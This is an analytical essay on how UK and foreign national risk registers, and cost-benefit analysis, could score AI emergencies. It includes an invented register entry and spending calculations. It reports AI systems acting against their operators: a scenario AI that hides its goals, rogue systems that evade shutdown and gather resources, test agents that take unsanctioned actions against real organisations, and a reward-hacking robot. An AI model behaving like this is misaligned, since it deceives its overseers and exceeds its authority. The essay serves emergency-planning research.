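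Each future has a score from 1 to 5 for every uncertainty. For example, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scores 5 for capability and 1 for safety, and its harms come from both misuse and accidents. The scores describe what the world of 2030 is like. Unlike the register's scores, which look similar, they don't measure how likely that world is or how many people it harms. The office called the scenarios a tool for exploring uncertainty, not predictions, and warned that parts of them might soon be out of date.

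Parts of them did, including "AI Disappoints", in which AI improves more slowly than many people expected and investors lose interest. By 2026 the office thought a clear disappointment unlikely. It cited figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time had risen from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

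The Government Office for Science therefore rewrote all five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (15 June 2026). Even the lowest capability score now represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Two of the new futures contain emergencies that the register lacks. In "Take-Off", the leading AI system hides its goals from its operators from 2029 onwards while it controls critical systems, and in the most extreme case it could threaten human existence in the following decade. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028, but rogue systems still cause service outages, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

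"Open Frontier" is the more useful of the two for emergency planners. It has the lowest possible score for capability, so a planner who doubts that AI will ever outperform human experts at everything still has a reason to prepare for the outages.

The office declined to estimate how likely any of the futures was. It argued that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation cannot resolve. That is reasonable for testing policy, but a risk owner cannot plot a scenario on the register's matrix without a likelihood. The office encourages departments to develop narrower scenarios for their own subjects, and one of these could be an acute risk entry for the register.

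Crisis exercises come closer to an emergency plan because the participants have to make decisions. The US government held its first AI exercise with companies in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders cannot reuse it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

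In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a country that had publicly funded an AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks. At first the officials could put pressure on its developer, but in the second half a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. The summary of the exercises gives no likelihood for this crisis, and the officials did not need one. But they had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

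FlowGPT is a misuse scenario, since people direct the attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington on a possible loss of control, in which participants had to act quickly on ambiguous intelligence. The ambiguity is probably realistic, because an operator may see only that some systems are behaving strangely.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines three scenarios for the US federal government, including loss of control. It calls all three plausible, which is a much looser test than a likelihood band. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers asked the US government to write contingency plans for AI risk scenarios and rehearse them regularly with companies.

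Estimating the likelihood of loss of control requires first defining it. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, but found that definitions varied widely. Some include failures that already occur in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The chance of a loss of control in the next five years is practically 100% under the broad definition, but experts disagree about whether it can happen at all under the narrow one. A risk owner would avoid much of this dispute by describing one particular event.

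### An invented entry

The table below illustrates what such an entry might look like. All its figures are invented and are not estimates by the government or anyone else.

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Event | AI agents spread through the poorly defended systems of 600 organisations, including a water company and 20 hospitals |
| Cause | The agents pursue a task from their operator in ways the operator did not intend |
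| Duration | Three days before anyone notices, then ten days to remove the agents from essential services |
| Horizon | Five years |
| Likelihood | 1–5% (score 3), with a range from under 0.2% to 5–25% and low confidence |
| Impact | Moderate (score 3) |
| Response capability | Ways to find and stop the agents, staff who can run services by hand, emergency water |
| Recovery | Most services return within two weeks, but some organisations need six months to rebuild their systems |

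In this scenario, 400,000 people lose mains water for up to five days. The hospitals work on paper and send ambulances elsewhere, and 60 people die because their treatment comes too late.

### Event: what is plausible?

The owner of the entry has to exclude highly unlikely versions of the event, and evidence from 2026 helps. In his September statement, Narayan described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents went well beyond what their operators intended. Some gained access to real systems outside the test, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Both behaviours therefore have precedents, but none of the incidents he described, which all occurred in testing or development, disrupted an essential service.

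AI Security Institute (AISI) staff ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. All 19 such actions failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they were forbidden to do there. A business would have no reason to switch off the safeguards, but it could easily give an agent internet access and forget to set limits.

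Tests of what models can do are a second kind of evidence. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, but only where the network had no active defences. This is a good reason to limit the illustrative entry to poorly defended organisations. A planner could call the same event in well-defended systems less plausible, although the absence of a capability in a test doesn't prove that newer models lack it.

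"Poorly defended" may also cover more organisations than it seems to. Narayan told Parliament that the organisations affected by the summer's incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. If agents can get into systems that meet these standards, a water company cannot assume that passing its last audit makes it safe.

The limit of what is plausible also moves with each new model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the main figure is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then substantially exceeded both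 trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that another version of Claude Mythos soon became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations.

An owner who excluded a scenario in November 2025 because no model could carry it out might therefore have had to restore it by the following summer. The best remedy is to state the assumption about capability in the entry, so that a new test result prompts a review. This would have been harder in 2023, when the Government Office for Science noted that there were no universally agreed measures of particularly dangerous characteristics in AI. AISI's measure is useful but covers only cyber tasks.

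### Cause and horizon: malicious or not?

The illustrative event does not fit the register's split between malicious and non-malicious risks. Nobody wants to disrupt the hospitals, but the agents might adapt, as an attacker would, when engineers try to repair the damage.

A real incident could also have mixed causes. In "Open Frontier", operators lose control of AI systems through misaligned goals, sabotage or failures that spread among several agents. Only sabotage is malicious, but a hospital would see the same effects in each case, and investigators might need weeks to establish the cause.

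The choice of category would change the score even if the danger stayed the same. Suppose the event has a 1.1% chance of happening within five years, which scores 3. If officials classified it as malicious, they would use a two-year period. At a constant rate, the chance over two years would be about 0.4%, which scores 2.

The rate would probably not be constant, either. If the risk doubled every year, the first two years would account for only about a tenth of the five-year total:

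If the amount doubles each year, years 1 to 5 total 31 parts (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Years 1 and 2 account for 3 of those parts, or about 10%.

The two-year chance would then be about 0.1%, which scores 1. More than half of the five-year risk would fall in the final year, when the agents might be very different from those the owner had in mind.

AISI's figures suggest that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, it would be about 34 times as great after two years and 7,000 times as great after five. The five-year figure is not a reliable forecast, since progress could slow long before then, but it shows why a scenario based on the models of 2026 is a poor guide to 2031.

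The risk could also fall. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises a US National Academies expert consultation, which concluded that AI would increase cyber risks in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination. A single five-year percentage would not show a rise followed by a fall.

Malicious risks have the shorter period because they can change quickly, and that reason applies equally to AI. It would make more sense to choose the period by how fast a risk changes than by whether somebody intends it. Two years is still long given how fast AI changes, but the owner could revise the entry sooner.

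### Likelihood without a track record

AISI's 122 runs are some of the only frequency data available, but they are of little use for this field. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of the runs. If that rate applied to ordinary use, a million tasks a day would produce 80,000 such episodes, and people would have noticed. The rate in ordinary use must be far lower, but we can't infer how much lower from the test.

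The failure of all 19 actions also offers only limited reassurance. They were not independent attempts, and even if they had been, 19 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 15%.

An owner could instead divide the event into steps and estimate each one. The invented numbers below show how this might work:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in ordinary use escape their operator's control at least once in five years | 90% | 90% |
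| If so, they spread to hundreds of organisations before anyone stops them | 2% | 30% |
| If so, they disrupt essential services on the scale of the scenario | 5% | 50% |
| All three | 0.09% | 13.5% |

The results cover four of the register's five bands. Their midpoint on the register's logarithmic scale is about 1.1%, which gives the score of 3. But an owner who had to plot a single dot could defend almost any score from 1 to 4.

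The steps are still worth writing down because they show where experts disagree. Two experts who give very different totals may agree about how often agents escape and disagree only about how quickly someone would stop them. Officials could then study that question, for instance by measuring how long organisations take to notice an intruder. Surveys of experts on the chance of an AI catastrophe would not help here, because they cover much worse events.

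The AI entry would be even vaguer than the entry for a digital outage, whose range covers three bands. Readers of the summary matrix would see only a dot without the range.

### Seven impact scores

Impact is easier to score than likelihood, because the owner can work from the consequences in the scenario. An owner who knows how many people lose their water does not need to know why the pumps stopped. The scores for the illustration might be:

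| Dimension | Consequence in the scenario | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths and 300 people seriously ill or injured | 3 |
| Behaviour | People buy up bottled water and avoid online services | 3 |
| Essential services | 400,000 people without mains water; 20 hospitals on paper records | 4 |
| Economy | 600 organisations lose £2 million each on average, or £1.2 billion in total | 4 |
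| Environment | A few spills of untreated sewage | 1 |
| Security | Police and cyber specialists leave other work for two weeks | 2 |
| International order | Agents also reach systems abroad, and other governments complain | 2 |

The scores for deaths and economic cost follow the published scale, and the rest are judgements. The median and the rounded average of the seven scores are both 3, so by either measure the event would have a moderate impact, like the register's cyber attack on a water company.

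The weak point is the figure of 600 organisations. Meteorologists can estimate how large an area a storm could cover, but software has no such physical limit. If the agents reached 6,000 organisations at the same average loss, the cost would be £12 billion and the economic score would rise to 5. Analysts could set a better limit by counting how many organisations use the same software, rely on the same data centres or lack staff to watch their networks at night. The officials in the RAND exercises had no such baseline for their own countries, so they could not decide which systems to protect first.

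### Duration, response and recovery

Most of the damage would depend on how quickly people noticed. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The three unnoticed days in the illustration come from this case.

Containment would also take much longer than an hour. AISI ran the agents itself and could stop them, but in the scenario they are on the systems of 600 organisations, many of which have no specialist staff. The operator may not know where all the agents are, and a hospital may be unable to disconnect a system without losing something its patients need.

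The list of capabilities would therefore include familiar ones, such as water tankers, generators and paper procedures. The UK government warns that the standard response may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose water, so the invented water company would need help from other regions. The new capabilities would include the means and authority to find and stop the agents, and contacts at AI and cloud companies who answer at any hour. The RAND participants also wanted experts who could assess a model without relying on its developer, since the developer might have reasons to play down the problem.

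The end of an AI emergency would be harder to identify than the end of a flood, because responders might remove every agent they could find and still miss some. "Take-Off" describes an extreme version of this, in which incidents appear isolated and fixes appear to work while the system conceals what it is doing. Even with much simpler agents, the government would need a rule for declaring the emergency over, such as 30 days without any sign of activity. Until then, cautious operators might keep some services offline, which would add to the cost.

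### When there is no response to plan

The entry would be much harder to write for the most extreme outcome, in which AI kills everyone or people permanently lose control of it. The impact score would be 5, the same as for any disaster with more than 1,000 deaths in the UK. The fields for response and recovery would be empty, because either no responders would be left or they could do nothing.

An owner might leave this outcome out because the register is for people who respond to emergencies, and an entry with no possible response would give them nothing to do. This is a better reason than treating the outcome as a highly unlikely extreme, because experts disagree about its probability. Nuclear risks offer a partial precedent. The public register has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, after which the UK would still have a functioning government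 that could deal with the consequences.

Leaving extinction out of the register is sensible only if somebody else is working to prevent it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise governments and developers to prevent emergencies as well as prepare for them, by building strong safety cultures and making systems secure by design. These measures would have to be in place before an emergency, so they belong in policy on how companies develop AI.

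The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly, not overnight. If so, there may be time to respond to a smaller incident and prevent a larger one, and planners should not treat the worst outcome as wholly separate from the milder ones.

### Several scenarios of rising severity

The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted governments to plan for a range of scenarios, and AI is a good candidate because so much about a single scenario would be arbitrary. The illustrative entry could be the middle one of three:

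| Level | What happens | What planners would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Agents enter 20 organisations, no essential service fails, and operators remove them within three days | A duty to report, and a way to warn other organisations |
| Regional | The illustrative entry, with 600 organisations | Staff to run services by hand, emergency water, teams to clear many sites at once |
| National | Power, water and communications fail together in several regions for two weeks, and agents return after operators remove them | Authority to shut down data centres, ways to communicate without the internet, an order for restoring services |

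Planners could see from this when more of the same preparation would no longer be enough. Twice as many water tankers would help if the regional event were twice as large, but they would do little in the national event if the drivers could not buy fuel or receive instructions. Before COVID-19, planners did not identify the point at which basic contact tracing would fail.

The levels could also supply the thresholds that the RAND participants lacked. If officials agreed in advance that the failure of any essential service moved an incident from the contained level to the regional one, they could act at that point without first debating whether it was a crisis. When a more capable model appeared, the owner could raise the likelihood of the higher levels without writing a new scenario.

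The main drawback is the time officials would need. With about 29 impact indicators per scenario, three scenarios would need about 87 estimates, many of them guesses. Expert panels would have to review them all and repeat much of the work when the technology changed. Katharine Hammond thought several pandemic scenarios were more than her unit could manage, and pandemics change far more slowly than AI.

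Adding scenarios can also cause confusion. A large incident may begin as a small one, so the owner would have to state whether the likelihood of the contained level includes incidents that later grow. Departments might prepare only for the contained level because it is cheap, then report that they have a plan for AI. Newspapers would probably quote the national level as a prediction.

The government could avoid much of this work by fully scoring only the regional and national levels, which need very different plans. The contained level could be an unscored variation with a short list of extra preparations. Its main use would be in exercises, where a water company could practise noticing the agents and deciding whom to call.

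## How do other countries' risk assessments treat AI?

Switzerland and the Netherlands publish national risk analyses, and the US government has commissioned a public assessment of risks to civilisation. All three assessments differ from the UK's register in ways that affect how they can cover AI.

| Country | Assessment | What it describes | How AI or digital technology appears |
|---|---|---|---|
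| UK | *National Risk Register 2026* | A reasonable worst case for each risk, with scores for likelihood and impact | A chronic risk with no score |
| Switzerland | *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* | A "major-intensity" scenario for each of 44 hazards, with the damage in francs | Digitalisation is one reason disasters are getting worse |
| Netherlands | Government-wide risk analysis of 2022 | Scenarios, slow-moving threats and "wild cards" | A separate analysis from 2024 finds that AI very likely amplifies existing threats |
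| United States | *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* of 2024 | How six global risks could unfold, with probabilities where feasible | One of the six risks, with a "deeply uncertain" likelihood |

### Switzerland: damage in francs

The Swiss method is the closest to the UK's. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (FOCP) writes a file on each hazard and plots the scenarios on a public online matrix, as FOCP's *Risk matrix and hazard files* explains. A pandemic and an electricity shortage were the greatest risks in the latest edition, according to Swissinfo's *Pandemics, electricity shortages considered biggest risks for Switzerland*.

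Switzerland's estimates come from a larger group than the UK's, where the department responsible for a risk makes the estimate and outside experts challenge it. About 270 experts took part, according to FOCP's *National risk analysis*. The office used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see the others' answers and then revise their own. This gives a single department less room to choose a convenient figure. It would help less with AI, because even a large group of experts can only produce an average of guesses when they have little evidence.

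The FOCP also estimates the total damage from each scenario in billions of francs, while the UK combines seven scores into one score from 1 to 5. An amount in francs has no upper limit, so a disaster costing 2 trillion francs would look far worse than one costing 50 billion, although both could get the top economic score in the UK. But somebody has to decide how many francs a death or a polluted lake is worth, and readers who disagree may not trust the total.

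The Swiss FOCP puts malicious hazards on a separate matrix and rates them by plausibility instead of estimating how often they will happen. This avoids falsely implying that anyone can calculate the frequency of terrorist attacks, but it makes an attack hard to compare with a flood. A plausibility index might suit AI, because officials could judge an escape by AI agents more plausible than a permanent loss of control without having to say whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%. But the FOCP would presumably group an AI accident with floods and earthquakes, whose frequency it has to estimate.

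FOCP's public brochure, *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), lists digitalisation among the forces making disasters more likely and more severe, along with climate change, urbanisation and geopolitical polarisation. The UK treats AI similarly, asking the owners of other risks to consider how AI could make them worse.

### The Netherlands: slow threats and wild cards

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of analysts, produces the Dutch government's national risk assessment, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid*. The assessment's method includes both slowly developing threats ("sluimerende dreigingen") and "wild cards", which are improbable events with very large effects. The UK covers slow threats in a separate document and normally excludes very improbable events. A Dutch analyst could in principle discuss the gradual loss of jobs to AI and a sudden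 loss of control over AI in the same assessment.

The Dutch government also published its main analysis of AI separately. The country's civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and its counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) jointly wrote *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), the letter that presented the analysis to parliament, it examines AI's effect on each of the six national security interests, which include territorial, physical, economic and ecological security. Its topics include AI in warfare, hackers' use of language models, and dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI.

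According to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, the Dutch agencies concluded that AI very likely amplifies existing threats to national security. "Very likely" describes the agencies' confidence that AI makes threats worse, not the chance of any particular event. A hospital manager could learn from this that the danger is growing, but not by how much or what to prepare for.

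The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* describes the 2022 assessment, which dates from the year ChatGPT came out, as still the government-wide framework. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) builds on that assessment and supports updates to how the government carries out its security strategy. Such supplements are quicker to write than a new national assessment, but readers have to work out which of the older judgements still hold.

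### The American law on global catastrophes

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Its examples of such threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It does not name AI, but it includes "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies.

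The Act made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating an assessment with other parts of the government, including the Treasury and NASA. The secretary had to report to Congress within a year and must do so again every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. For individual threats, Congress required these estimates only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible". Congress also asked for a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones.

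Congress asked about much larger disasters than the UK register covers. The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the research from a centre run by RAND, an American research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale whose lowest category is "millions or fewer" deaths. Counting only UK deaths, the UK's pandemic scenario would fall in that category, although it gets the register's top impact score.

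The researchers also considered damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities, such as people's health and control over their surroundings. They reasoned that an event could be catastrophic with relatively few deaths if it halted government and the economy. This matters for AI because a permanent loss of human control could be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

### A figure for volcanoes but not for AI

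According to its RAND page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible". This is often feasible for natural hazards that have left a record in rocks or that astronomers can observe. The table gives the average interval between events and the resulting chance of at least one event in the Act's 30-year period, assuming a constant rate.

| Event | Average interval or likelihood | Chance within 30 years |
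|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m across, which could devastate a city | 100 years | 26% |
| Supervolcano eruption | 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Asteroid about 300 m across, which could devastate a country | 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 km across, with global effects | 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | No estimate |

How well a risk can be estimated doesn't depend only on whether its cause is natural or human. Willis and colleagues quote estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to over 80%, and put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at under 1%. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common but little evidence about how likely an engineered one is.

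There is little data from past events and little rigorous modelling to help estimate the risks from AI. These risks are also uncertain because the disasters AI might contribute to are themselves hard to estimate. Estimating the chance that AI will cause a nuclear war, for example, would require a credible estimate of the chance of nuclear war without AI, and the researchers thought no such estimate existed. Unlike the chance of a volcanic eruption, the chance of an AI disaster also depends on what companies and governments decide to do about safety.

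The researchers could have used surveys instead. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The figure was also 5% in an identical survey in 2016, and 2% in a similar one in 2019. In another study, 80 participants estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

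Willis and colleagues reported these figures but did not adopt any of them as their estimate. A 5% chance by 2050 would make an AI catastrophe about 25 times as likely as a supervolcano eruption in the next 30 years, but listing the two probabilities together would hide how different their evidence is. The volcano figure is based on a geological record with at least 47 such eruptions, and the AI figure on the opinions of 80 people, 32 of whom had expertise in AI.

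The RAND study instead described how each disaster could happen. Such a description can show where someone could intervene, which steps experts understand, and where a plan would fail. The study is therefore a useful precedent for officials who want to write an AI scenario but have no credible number to put beside it.

### What "deeply uncertain" does not settle

The researchers gave no probability but still made strong judgements about AI. They called the likelihood of an AI takeover unknowable over a period such as 100 years, but found "no compelling evidence" that one could occur within 30. Their note on confidence levels warns that low confidence does not mean low probability, but a reader could easily take the 30-year finding to mean that the probability is low. If the evidence is as poor as they say, the lack of compelling evidence is only a weak reason for reassurance.

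Their forecast for the next decade is also inconsistent. One table lists the risk from AI as increasing, and they say it will grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Elsewhere they say the uncertainties are too large to say with any confidence how the risk will change. They may have meant that the risk is probably rising by an unknown amount, which would be a reasonable view and more useful to a planner than "deeply uncertain" on its own.

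The researchers described ideas about how a takeover might cause a catastrophe as "thought exercises" without an empirical basis. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, have since provided some evidence about the early stages of a loss of control. An assessment written today could draw on that evidence, although it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

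The Act doesn't require another report until ten years after the first. That interval is sensible for supervolcanoes, since the chance of an eruption will hardly change in that time, but it is much too long for AI. The UK lets risk owners update their entries whenever the evidence changes, which suits AI better.

### AI as an amplifier

The RAND study, like the Dutch analysis, mainly treats AI as something that makes other dangers worse. Willis and colleagues point out that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no physical effect of its own. It could do harm by helping someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, or by influencing an important system in ways people did not intend.

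In the nuclear war scenario, AI is unlikely to launch a weapon by itself and more likely to give a human commander a false warning of an enemy attack, leading the commander to order a real one in response. In the electricity scenario, attackers send people fake discount offers that encourage them to use power when demand is already at its peak. The resulting blackout could affect hospitals.

Accidents are a much larger part of this assessment than of the UK's AI entry. The researchers explain that developers often train an AI system to pursue a measurable goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, developers tried to train a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. A similar mistake in a power station could cause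 an emergency without an attacker.

Describing AI as an amplifier is useful because it connects AI to disasters whose consequences experts already understand. But the lack of a physical effect of its own is a weak reason to deny AI a separate scenario. A computer virus has no physical effect of its own either, yet the UK has several entries for cyber attacks. The study compares AI that might copy itself and evade detection to computer worms, programs that spread from one machine to another. A worm does more than amplify the risk of a hospital closing, because the hospital's staff also have to find and remove it.

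### Two ways to plan for recovery

For each risk, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce its effects, and respond and recover. Their suggestions for AI include safer systems, human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release and a pause in development. But they consider response and recovery "inapplicable" to AI because a catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways.

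This seems wrong even on the study's own evidence. If AI contributed to a nuclear war, people would need the food and medicine stockpiles that the researchers recommend for nuclear war. In their final chapter, the researchers say a more resilient society and better civil defence would help with many, and possibly all, of the six risks. Recovery may be impossible after human extinction, but the study also covers AI disasters that would leave most people alive.

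Congress took a more practical approach in another part of the same Act. It told the government to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to its existing emergency plans. Under the U.S. Code, the authors of the strategy have to make the following assumptions:

- Catastrophic incidents have destroyed critical infrastructure or taken it offline at multiple levels, possibly including transport, communications, energy, healthcare and water.
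- State and local governments have been hit equally hard or can barely function.
- The emergency is too large for those governments to handle under existing disaster laws.
- The armed forces cannot help much, because they are fighting a conflict or the disaster has affected them too.

This worst case has no specified cause or probability, and it is far more extreme than the UK's scenarios for individual risks. A planner who doubts that AI could cause such a disaster can still use the American assumptions, because a war or a solar storm might cause one.

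Like any plan based only on common consequences, the strategy would not prompt officials to ask how to find and stop AI agents that were still doing damage. Congress did at least require FEMA to test the strategy by leading an exercise within a year of its addition to the plans. Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy has since moved in a different direction. In March 2025, President Trump argued in *Executive Order 14239—Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025) that state and local governments, and even individuals, were best placed to manage preparedness. This may work well for local floods, but the Act's strategy is for disasters in which state and local governments can barely function.

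The White House also ordered a US National Risk Register within 240 days, which put the deadline in mid-November 2025. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, the register should identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure. A register that followed this wording closely could leave out AI accidents, which are neither natural nor malign. The 2022 Act's phrase "intentional or accidental threats" covers AI better.

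The memo says the order also calls for a review of federal policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach". An all-hazards approach plans for the consequences that different emergencies share, as the UK does. If the United States relied less on this approach, it would have a stronger reason to write a specific plan for AI, because its general plans would cover less of an AI emergency.

FEMA's future has also been in question. President Trump set up a council in January 2025 for a "full-scale review" of the agency, and the council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An agency under such a review may find it harder to focus on a catastrophe that has never happened.

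### Which parts of the UK method are choices?

These assessments all depend heavily on expert judgement, since no country has enough experience of its worst disasters to rely on statistics alone. They also all describe events to help people plan. The British, Dutch and American assessments all emphasise AI's effect on other risks, probably in part because those risks already have experts, data and responsible departments.

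A register does not, however, have to use a single main scenario. RAND's asteroid estimates give a separate frequency for each of three sizes, forming a rough probability distribution. A reader can see that a city-sized disaster is fairly likely and a global one extremely unlikely. The UK could likewise give AI incidents of different sizes their own likelihoods, although the ranges would be very wide.

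The Dutch method shows that separating acute and chronic risks is also a choice. AI can do gradual damage for years and then cause a sudden emergency, and covering both in a single document would make that connection easier to see.

The UK's period of two or five years also suits responders, who need to know what to buy and practise now. The 30-year American period lets analysts consider AI systems that don't exist yet, but they can say much less about those systems. Using both would make sense for AI. Emergency planners could work from a scenario based on current systems, while AI regulators looked further ahead.

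The amount of information made public also varies. The UK bases its public register on a classified assessment. Switzerland publishes its scenarios for malicious hazards, and FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) explains how the country scores risks. The Dutch intelligence services wrote their AI analysis for a broad audience, and the RAND researchers publicly described how AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Governments have good reason to hide the weak points of a particular power station. There seems to be less reason for the UK to withhold an outline of the loss-of-control scenarios in its science department's AI risk register, if such details are removed.

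## How would a cost-benefit analysis treat the same risk?

Responders use a reasonable worst case to decide how large an emergency to prepare for, while economists use a probabilistic cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a policy would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. To do this, economists need a probability for every outcome that matters, including those too unlikely for a risk register, and an estimate of how much the policy would change each one.

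### The calculation, step by step

For a single kind of disaster, the formula is:

Net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

- p₀ is the probability of the disaster without the policy.
- p₁ is its probability with the policy.
- L is the loss if the disaster happens, in pounds, including a value for the lives lost.
- C is the cost of the policy, including any benefits that people give up because of it.

If the policy would also make the disaster less damaging, the analyst subtracts the expected loss with the policy (p₁ × L₁) from the expected loss without it (p₀ × L₀).

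Most risks have several possible outcomes, so the analyst lists them, does the calculation for each and adds the results. The table shows this for an imaginary rule that would make companies monitor their AI agents. The first row is the incident from the illustrative register entry. All the figures are invented except the value of £2 million per life, which is close to what UK officials use for road safety.

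| Outcome within five years | Loss | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional incident, 60 deaths | £1.3 billion | 1.1% | 0.6% | £6.5 million |
| National failure of power, water and communications | £100 billion | 0.1% | 0.06% | £40 million |
| Catastrophe, 7 million deaths | £14 trillion | 0.01% | 0.009% | £140 million |

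The total is £186.5 million. Discounting then reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. At the UK Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% a year, losses avoided five years from now would be worth about £157 million today. If the rule cost £100 million, its net benefit would be about £57 million.

Without the last row, the same rule would produce a net loss of £61 million. Three-quarters of its benefit comes from reducing the probability of a catastrophe by only 1 in 100,000, a change far too small to measure. A reasonable worst case based on the regional incident would leave out the other two rows.

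### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they appraise safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

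That is only the value of removing the risk. To work out how much to spend, Jones also has to assume how well the money would work. His main calculation assumes that:

- without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes at the end of a ten-year period
- spending can remove at most half of this risk
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further pound would achieve less
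- the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of average consumption
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Even then the risk would fall only from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
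|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

A cost-benefit analysis supports spending less on a risk when the money would reduce it too little to justify the expense, and also when a smaller amount would achieve most of the possible reduction.

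Jones also finds that it can be best to spend nothing. This happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective, because even the first dollar would then save less than it cost. Solving his equation with his other main assumptions unchanged shows that spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. On this analysis, a government that thinks the risk is 0.2% should spend nothing and one that thinks it is 0.5% should spend something, although no evidence available today could show which figure is right.

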